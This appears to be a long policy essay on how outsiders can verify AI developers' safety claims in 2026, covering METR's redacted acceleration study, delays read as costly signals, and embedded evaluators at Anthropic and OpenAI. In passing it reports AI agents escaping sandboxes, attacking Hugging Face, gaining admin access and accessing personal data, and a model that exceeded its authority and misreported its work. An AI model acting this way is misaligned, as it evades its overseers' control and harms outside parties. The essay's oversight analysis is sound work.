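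A 12-fold gain for individuals could produce only about a twofold gain for the company if it applied to 55% of the necessary work and the other 45%, such as waiting for experiments to finish, took as long as before. The polls may also be wrong.

METR had good reason to suspect this. In a 2025 experiment, METR researchers gave 16 experienced software developers 246 tasks and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract. The developers believed afterwards that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but it had increased their time by 19%. The AI tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, so the slowdown is weak evidence about Anthropic in 2026. But the experiment still shows that skilled people can misjudge even whether AI is making them faster or slower.

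Anthropic had relied on a staff survey before. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about automated research and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. The survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised its sample size, the way Anthropic had framed it and the lack of detail in its questions, and noted that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered an earlier reported fourfold gain and judged it very unlikely that AI was helping Anthropic as much as if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour.

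### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material. METR was free to publish its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks and its detailed description of the data it had seen. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but said that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide.

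Readers therefore have to trust that the missing evidence exists, that it supports the conclusions and that METR weighed it sensibly. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", given how important the questions are.

The missing analysis of bottlenecks matters most for predictions. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. METR said it had seen no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, but its view had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Readers can't examine the evidence they would need to judge whether Cotra's extrapolation is plausible. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and hasn't seen the unredacted report either.

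Publishing everything wouldn't have settled the matter either. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. METR's own staff also disagreed, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's text published by uncutnews.ch. Most of those on the project accepted the estimate of about twofold, but the team remained considerably uncertain.

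METR also listed reasons why its estimate of the acceleration could be wrong in either direction. The estimate could be too low because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, because further automation could add to them, or because AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world effects. It could be too high because factors other than AI contributed, because AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. A slow earlier period can inflate the ratio considerably. If scores rose by 10 points a year before and rise by 19 now, the ratio is 1.9, but if a more typical earlier rate was 12 points, the ratio is only about 1.6.

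Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said that explaining what was driving the speedup would reveal commercially sensitive information and risk showing others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still weighing the pros and cons. He also said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, and that the study showed why embedded evaluators, which the company was planning separately, were a good idea.

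His argument is reasonable for training methods, because a fast developer's secrets could speed up a slower one. But safety and commercial interest would justify the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell which mattered more. Anthropic did let METR publish unwelcome conclusions, which counts against the idea that it was simply suppressing bad news. A second inspector with the same access could reduce the need to trust METR without revealing the methods to rivals.

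### A public figure and a private one

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it told an inspector. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a more uncertain private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

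The public statement may have been accurate on Anthropic's best estimate, but it omitted how close that estimate was to two. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety framework uses it as a threshold. According to Cotra's summary, a model crosses it if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. In early November,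 Anthropic said in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought it already had, and by 10 November Anthropic was treating the threshold as reached.

METR's confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the measurement can't show whether Anthropic was above or below the threshold of two in October, let alone in July. Anthropic could know that its staff had followed the procedure for assessing the threshold without knowing whether their answer was right. A company would have less room to choose the convenient interpretation under a rule that took effect whenever two was plausible, not only when it was the best estimate.

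### How much a developer knows about itself

A developer can verify some of the six claims about itself, but not that its speed makes the world safer. It can most reliably verify claims about its procedures, because it can compare its records with its rules. For an earlier review, Anthropic gave METR an internal review of its own risk report and five passages missing from the public version, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. An inspector could use such documents to check the company's account of what its staff did.

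A developer also knows its models' test scores before anyone else, but it can still be unsure what they mean. Anthropic's best-informed researchers couldn't say exactly how much AI was speeding up their own work. Developers can miss bad behaviour too, as OpenAI did when its tests failed to catch an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Transformer argued that outside experts might have spotted it. A developer can't be certain of its safeguards either, because a successful attack may use a method that nobody at the company has tried.

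Leaders know what they intend now, but they can't be sure what they would do if a delay cost billions of dollars, or what their successors would do.

A developer that claims its speed makes the world safer also needs to know how careful its rivals are, but it sees them only from outside. Even if it knew everything about itself, it couldn't establish that it was more careful than they were. METR's high-access study covered only Anthropic, so it couldn't show whether OpenAI was speeding up as much or had better safeguards.

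Publishing predictions would make a developer's claim about what would otherwise have happened easier to judge. Suppose a developer releases a model in March because it expects a rival to release an equally capable one in May. If it publishes that forecast in advance, outsiders can later check the date. If its rivals repeatedly released their models later than it predicted, it would have been overstating its need to hurry. But even a correct forecast wouldn't prove the claim, because the rival might have waited until August if it hadn't seen the March release.

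## What delays and promises reveal about a developer's intentions

Outsiders can't observe what an AI company's leaders intend, so they have to judge by what the leaders say and what the company gives up. In 2026, leaders of several companies called for a slower pace, and their companies postponed training runs and held back finished models.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. Cheap talk can still be informative when both sides want the listener to know the truth, as when a driver signals a turn. It is much less useful when the speaker wants to be believed whether or not the statement is true, as an AI company does when it says it puts safety first.

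In 1973 the economist Michael Spence used education to explain how an action can be more informative than a statement. Suppose employers can't tell able workers from less able ones, and pay 2 to anyone with a degree and 1 to everyone else. If a degree takes effort worth 0.75 to an able worker and 1.5 to a less able one, only the able worker gains by getting it. Employers can then treat the degree as evidence of ability, even if the course taught nothing useful.

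In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) applies signalling theory to AI companies and argues that a company's ethical commitments can't show good intentions on their own. They are informative only if the companies that make them behave better. That depends partly on cost, since a company can send a low-cost signal without changing its behaviour much, while a high-cost one may leave it unable to compete. It also depends on what Rosenstock calls fakeability, or how hard it is to send the signal without doing what it stands for.

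The figures in this example are made up for illustration. Suppose a developer that delays a release loses sales and competitive position worth 10. A careful developer values the added safety at 6, and a careless one doesn't value it at all. Either would gain trust worth 7 from customers, staff and regulators. The careful developer gains 3 by delaying (6 + 7 − 10) and the careless one loses 3 (7 − 10), so only the careful one delays, and observers can infer that it is careful. If the trust is worth 12 instead, the careful developer gains 8 and the careless one gains 2, so both delay and observers can't use the delay to tell which is careful.

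If the trust were worth less than 4, even the careful developer wouldn't delay. With these costs, a delay therefore shows that a developer is careful only when the trust is worth between 4 and 10. As people worry more about AI, looking careful becomes more valuable, and a developer has to sacrifice more to prove that it is careful. When trust is worth 12, for example, a delay that costs the careful developer 9 and the careless one 15 would again leave the careful developer 3 better off and the careless one 3 worse off.

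Observers can also misread a delay that benefits the developer in other ways. If the careless developer could use the time to fix its product or protect its trade secrets, and valued that at 4, it would gain 1 by delaying even when trust was worth only 7. And a delay shows at most that a developer will make sacrifices for safety, not that it is good at making its systems safe.

### What developers held back in 2026

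| When | Developer | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of its Mythos-class models | About four months |
| Summer | OpenAI | Some training | Two weeks |
| Summer | Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
| By mid-September | Meta | Release of a Muse model | Unclear |
| From late September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | Until it had more safeguards |
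| From late September | Google | Wide access to Gemini 4 Argon | At least several weeks |
| October | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks |
| From 30 November | Anthropic | Use of new frontier models in capability research | 14 days per model |

According to Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*, Amodei listed the Mythos decision in October among nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. He wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" while it built stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic also gave up four months of general sales.

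Outsiders could confirm part of this. Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* reported that roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, had access to Mythos from April. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, acknowledged that he was taking Anthropic's word about the danger, but reasoned that a false claim would quickly have backfired with so many large firms involved. Google, as a competitor, had a particular reason to dispute a false claim. But the partners couldn't confirm when Anthropic first had the model, or why it was waiting. Big Technology asked whether the talk of danger was a cover story for a shortage of computing power. If Anthropic couldn't have served the public anyway, it gave up much less by waiting than it appeared to.

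A developer can also use a model while withholding it from the public. Anthropic's staff worked with Mythos before the public could. According to a SemiAnalysis article quoted in Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, Anthropic finished Claude 3.5 Opus in 2024 but used it to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of releasing it. A developer that does this loses sales of the larger model, but its research still benefits. The Mythos delay is therefore better evidence that Anthropic would give up revenue than that it would slow its own progress.

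One of Amodei's smaller examples is easier to check. He said that Anthropic's biological safeguards are so strict that biologists joke about them and rivals use them as a selling point against the company. Any customer can test this by asking Claude and a competing model the same harmless biology questions and comparing which ones they refuse. Anthropic also keeps losing or irritating customers for as long as the safeguards stay this strict, so it can't earn the credit with a single sacrifice.

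OpenAI's training pauses followed incidents. Axios reported that Altman said the attack on Hugging Face forced the company to pause its own training. A careless company would probably have paused too, because its customers, the government and the victims were all watching. In the worked example, the company stood to lose more from lost trust than from the delay. The pause may have made people safer, but it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if nobody were watching.

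The September pause is somewhat more informative, mainly because OpenAI itself reported the incident behind it when it might have kept quiet. On 20 September a research agent that was supposed to work offline found a way round its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI reported the incident five days after it happened, and also stopped other work with its most capable models. The pause didn't cover less capable models, so OpenAI could give them the freed computing power, as it had largely done with Astra's in August.

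OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on the eve of its annual developer conference, the same day Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5, and gave up an October launch. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what it had done. Only OpenAI could confirm the test results, but few companies would invent a finding that their new product is deceptive.

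OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work, so a company that cared only about sales might have made the same choice. OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions of GPT-6, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than seven weeks after the start of October, which limits how much OpenAI can have lost.

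Anthropic's summer pause resembled OpenAI's. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, the pause followed two incidents that Anthropic reported in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. The pause covered higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. Other training evidently continued, because two of the unreleased models that METR identified finished training between August and October.

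Outsiders know least about the decisions at Google and Meta. Google restricted early access to Gemini 4 Argon, and Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Argon was still being evaluated in late October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz thought it was almost certainly no match for Claude Opus 5.5, because otherwise people would have heard much more about it. A developer gives up less by holding back a model that wouldn't have led anyway. Google released another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 10 November.

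Google and Meta also earn most of their money from advertising, while Anthropic depends on selling access to its models, so the same delay costs Anthropic a larger share of its revenue. Spence's employers could rely on a degree as a sign of ability because more able people found it easier to earn. If the cost of a delay depends mostly on how rich a company is, a short delay by a rich company is weak evidence of how much it cares about safety.

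### The six-week delay and the 14-day wait

Anthropic delayed pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text, by six weeks. This delay is the best candidate for a costly signal because no scandal forced it. Amodei said it wasn't due to an incident or to a credible concern that one had occurred (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). He called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Six weeks is also nearly as long as the median stay in first place.

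Some of the benefit was commercial, however. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic said in its share prospectus that it had delayed the run to better protect its model weights and intellectual property from theft. A stolen model could do great harm, but a company with no interest in safety would also want to protect its most valuable property. The alignment work that Amodei says the delay allowed is better evidence of concern for safety, but outsiders can't tell how much of the time went to it.

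Anthropic still released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, in the month when the postponed run was due to start, and it could keep improving models it had already pre-trained. The effects of the delay will mostly appear in 2027, when the next generation arrives later than it might have. But The Straits Times reported that Anthropic also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Postponing internal use reveals more about the company's intentions than pausing releases does, because it deprives its own researchers of a better tool.

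The 14-day wait, which began as a voluntary experiment on 30 November, has a similar purpose. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making later models more capable. This sets research back by less than two weeks, because researchers can carry on with the previous model. If the new model would make them 10% more productive, they would lose about a day and a half of research by waiting. The loss would be much larger if new models sped up the work dramatically, which is also when the wait would be most useful.

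Tech Trenches objects that alignment, security and safety work is exempt, and that Anthropic itself decides what counts. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge such cases, but he doesn't say that anyone checks the 14-day wait or publishes a log of how staff use the model. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, so he evidently thinks 14 is too few. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. The wait limits that work, so lengthening it could become expensive for Anthropic.

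### What a prospectus can prove

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for the training run or will see the day it starts. Tech Trenches makes this objection to the six-week delay, and it applies to most of the other delays too. In the worked example, a developer that could invent a delay would gain 7 in trust without giving anything up. Lying would be worthwhile unless the expected penalty exceeded 7, so a 20% chance of losing 50 would deter it, but a 10% chance wouldn't.

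The best reply is that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus, filed on 26 October, which stated that it had "recently" chosen to delay pre-training a new frontier model "for more than a month". Investors can sue over a materially false statement in such a document, and under American law they generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Tech Trenches, though hostile to Anthropic, concludes from this that something was moved. The date of the filing also shows that Anthropic didn't make up the delay for Amodei's essay five weeks later.

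But securities law protects investors, and it does more to stop a company from hiding bad news than from exaggerating a sacrifice. If the run had started on time, shareholders would have had little to complain about, since their company would be further ahead than they thought. The law did get some bad news disclosed. According to NDTV, Anthropic said in the same filing that four models had reached real computer systems from a test environment, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. One model found a stored password, gained administrator access to another organisation's system and accessed someone's personal data. A prospectus is therefore better evidence of incidents than of a delay's purpose or length, and "more than a month" could mean five weeks or ten.

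The rise in Anthropic's share price is some evidence against the argument that the delay was costly. The shares were up about 8% in early trading on 30 November, the day Amodei published his essay. They were up 10.5% by midday and reached a record $122.18 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. If investors reward companies for delaying, a company that cares little about safety also has a reason to delay.

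The rise doesn't show that they did. Investors had known since October about a delay of more than a month. finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Is Up Today* (2026) attributed the rise to a rebound in AI shares, and Anthropic's shares had also risen in the previous session, after falling 26.5% in their first four days. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explained that funds tracking MSCI's indexes also had to buy the stock, because MSCI was adding it at the close of trading that day. At most, the price shows that investors didn't treat a six-week delay as a disaster.

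Critics also find the timing of Anthropic's warnings suspicious. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company called for an industry-wide slowdown in June, days after it had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares. The timing is weak evidence either way. Anthropic released new models on 22 September, 28 September and 9 November, and spent months preparing its share sale, so almost anything it published would have come close to a launch or a financial event.

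### Promises that wait for someone else

Many of the developers' promises require nothing until somebody else acts. In its 2018 Charter, for example, OpenAI promised to help a value-aligned, safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first. It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. OpenAI had no significant product to lose at the time, but keeping the promise in 2026 could mean giving up tens of billions of dollars a year.

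OpenAI also decides whether a rival has met the Charter's conditions, which are that the rival is closer to AGI than OpenAI, is careful, and has good values. While OpenAI and Anthropic are about equally advanced, OpenAI can reasonably say that neither is ahead. And a company that believes it is the safer one will be slow to decide that its rival deserves help. OpenAI can therefore keep competing with Anthropic without breaking the Charter, so the fact that it does compete doesn't show whether the Charter was sincere.

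Statements about slowing down have a similar weakness. Anthropic's slowdown pledge in June applied only if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches. Leaders at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also said they would slow down if others did. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as saying that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own, but that the whole industry had to do the rest of pacing together. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported that Anthropic also warned investors that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar safety measures. Anthropic's condition for slowing down might therefore never be met.

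Two developers can each sincerely promise to slow down if the other does, yet these promises may change nothing. Both keep their word if both slow down, but they also keep it if neither does, because each is waiting for the other.

A slowdown that requires every developer to join becomes less likely as the number of developers grows. If each of five developers has an independent 80% chance of joining, all five will join only 33% of the time. A promise to slow down once any four have agreed would take effect 74% of the time. But if only four joined, they would have to accept that the fifth might overtake them, which is harder if the fifth is already near the front.

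A promise can also have no effect because nobody has defined when it applies. In a post by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, on 30 November, OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment. As Tech Trenches pointed out, the post gave no numeric threshold, timeline or enforcement body. OpenAI could therefore keep building more capable systems as long as it believed it could control them.

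The employees who signed the petition on pacing made the more practical request that the US government support developing tools for slowing automated AI research. As Mowshowitz explained in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the 1,224 signatories didn't ask companies to change their pace immediately. This also postpones the slowdown, but it deals with a real obstacle, since companies willing to slow down together still need a way to start.

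*Coordinated Pausing*, a GovAI proposal, describes how developers could pause together. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and if a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development work. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too. The developers then analyse the danger, add safeguards, and resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds. Because a test result starts the pause, no company has to go first and hope that the others follow.

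Under such a scheme, the discovery that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face could have immediately paused similar work at Anthropic and Google. Instead, each company reacted mainly to its own incidents, and Anthropic launched a new model the same day OpenAI shelved one.

Each developer also loses less from a joint pause, because its rivals stop too. If the loss in the worked example fell from 10 to 3, the careful developer would be 3 better off pausing, even if it earned no trust. The careless developer would pause too if doing so earned it a little trust or if refusing carried a modest penalty. This makes a joint pause easier to achieve but less useful for telling careful developers from careless ones, since both would comply.

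The scheme's obvious weakness is that a developer might hide a failed test or design an easy one. In one version, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure, which works badly if the public doesn't know about the failure. A developer would have less reason to hide a failure if reporting it also stopped its rivals, but a company that was behind might then be tempted to report one to hold back the leader. Developers would have to agree on the tests in advance, and somebody independent would have to run them.

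Relations between the people in charge may also matter. Amodei led research at OpenAI before he left to found Anthropic, and he and Altman reportedly distrust each other. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* described Amodei as "at war" in 2025, partly with others in the industry. Both men called for slower development in September 2026, but they can agree about the danger without trusting each other to act on it. Amodei's doubts about OpenAI may be better informed than an outsider's because he worked there, but he also competes with it.

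A distrustful rival needs more costly signals to be convinced that a developer is careful. Suppose a careful developer is four times as likely as a careless one to make a certain delay. A rival that was 50% confident that the developer was careful should become 80% confident after seeing the delay, but a rival that started at 20% should rise only to 50%. In the assurance game described earlier, taking care is worthwhile for a developer only if it is more than 50% confident that its rival is careful, so the distrustful rival would still be on the borderline. A second delay, if it was independent and equally informative, would raise its confidence to 80%.

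Altman and Amodei could build trust by repeatedly making sacrifices that the other could verify, but that takes time, and either might dismiss the other's delays as marketing. An agreement triggered for both by test results would require less trust, because each would only have to believe the people running the tests, even if he distrusted the other.

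## Inspection from inside and outside the companies

If test results are going to determine when rivals slow down, both sides have to trust whoever reports them. The public also needs someone it can trust to report on frontier developers, because most of the evidence about them is secret and some of it should stay secret. In September 2026 Amodei and then Altman promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies and report what they found.

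### Vouching for secret evidence

An evaluator can examine confidential records, judge whether they support a company's claim, and publish its judgement without releasing the records. The value of that judgement depends on how often the evaluator would endorse a false claim. In a hypothetical case, an evaluator endorses 90% of true claims and, because its tests miss some faults, 30% of false ones. Someone who was 50% confident in a claim should become 75% confident when this evaluator endorses it.

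Now suppose the company hires three such evaluators, who work independently, and publishes only a favourable report. A false claim has a 66% chance of getting at least one endorsement. A reader who knows how the company chose the report should be only 60% confident in the claim, even though every evaluator was honest.

Anthropic lists four things an evaluator needs, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The evaluator must be competent enough to notice when a test has failed, for instance because a model is pretending to be aligned. It must also be financially and operationally independent of the company, have access to the training and safeguards as well as the finished model, and be free to publish. Competence and access make an evaluator less likely to endorse a false claim by mistake, and independence and the right to publish stop the company from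 filtering the results.

An evaluator also needs the right to disclose that the company removed something from its report. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the company cut the worst finding.

Evaluators have often worked without these rights. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations, all under confidentiality agreements, rather than as audits. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

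The companies' main worry is that evaluators will leak trade secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes automatic monitoring of its systems for signs of intrusion, and security tests or audits at least once a year. The worry has some basis. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its infrastructure, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

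Evaluators also have secrets to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) uses the term "mutual privacy problem" for cases where each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. A developer that sees the test questions in advance can train its model to answer them. An evaluator who works on the developer's computers may struggle to keep the questions hidden.

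### METR's researchers at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR researchers company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. The researchers did not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Outside those areas, Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk.

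Excluding architecture could matter for safety, because a model's architecture affects how much reasoning it can do without writing any of it down. But architecture is also one of the things a rival would most like to know about.

METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

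These are the terms of the highest of three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; the evaluator can publicly challenge redactions |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR was the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was in the first tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Anthropic was also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, to test its models' capabilities and behaviour.

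The first tier does little to reassure an outsider, since Anthropic could suppress an unwelcome report. Anthropic starts there to give a new evaluator time to learn how the models work and establish a working relationship. That may justify a trial period, but the evaluator's conclusions deserve much less weight until the trial ends.

Anthropic reached its terms with METR after some hard bargaining. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as recently as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Weeks earlier, Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". One of the two sources said Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its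 discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

The agreement is still voluntary. METR did its earlier study of acceleration at Anthropic, published three weeks after the announcement, under terms that let the company remove any non-public information. Limiting redactions to narrow categories should leave more of the evidence in METR's future reports, although Anthropic could still interpret "architecture" broadly.

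METR has contradicted Anthropic in public, for example over the February risk report and its survey of only 16 employees. This makes METR's endorsements of Anthropic more credible.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against the company. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks have teams of examiners, who rotate and can draw on decades of earlier examinations. Krell expects six researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave important ones unread.

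They may not have to read everything, though he is right that they can't. Suppose each of the six reads 40 records of agents' work a day for 250 days. That makes 60,000 records a year, a tiny fraction of the total if the company's agents carry out a million tasks a day. But a random sample of 60,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one instance of a fault that occurs in one task out of 20,000.

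Sampling works less well for a rare event that matters even if it happens only once, such as a model copying itself to an outside server. It also requires complete records and an evaluator who can recognise the fault. Both were hard to secure in the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI first offered METR and Redwood Research two days on site, which became six days over three visits. According to Reuters, a more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. The researchers had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. These agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.

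A more serious difference from banking is legal power. American bank regulators can demand records, fine a bank and order it to stop a dangerous practice, and the bank doesn't choose who examines it. METR has none of these powers, and Anthropic, which invited it in, could decline to do so again.

METR's influence comes mainly from publicity, where it has an advantage over American bank examiners, whose reports on individual banks are normally confidential. Legal power helps only if regulators use it. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank found that supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023.

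An evaluator can also depend on a company without taking its money. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can work without fees from developers, but it still needs their permission to do this kind of work. METR and Redwood Research said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report on Hugging Face. They also said OpenAI's feedback affected the report's structure, emphasis and tone, but that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed.

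A regulator could reduce this dependence by choosing the evaluator, or by guaranteeing it access for several years regardless of what it publishes. In September, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter asking for evaluators to have broad access, control over their own findings and protection from retaliation.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations:

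| Assessor | What it examines | Time or access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors | Six people for four months | OpenAI chooses which staff they can speak to |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for faults such as deception | Six weeks from early December | No published results on models used only inside OpenAI |
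| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Intermediate versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Researchers working inside OpenAI | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes the same about the programme as a whole in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he considers the four evaluators good choices and welcomes the work because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do it. OpenAI links the agreements to the White House Accord, which asks for less than Altman had promised.

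The rules on talking to staff are especially restrictive. Apollo Research can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI decides whom to authorise. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can therefore use an employee's remark to decide where to look, but a worried employee may be reluctant to speak if OpenAI will hear about it.

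Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, also criticised the lack of access to Slack, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no settled standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Under Transluce's terms, the public won't get results on at least one model that its staff will study. Much of the danger comes from models in internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model shortly before release couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which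 has authority over the company, and everyone else will have to trust that committee to act on them.

Some of the terms protect the assessors' independence. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not merely because the information looks bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can publicly explain the limits of its work, and it plans to list the questions it couldn't assess. Transluce takes no payment and will publish which requests for further access OpenAI approved or refused.

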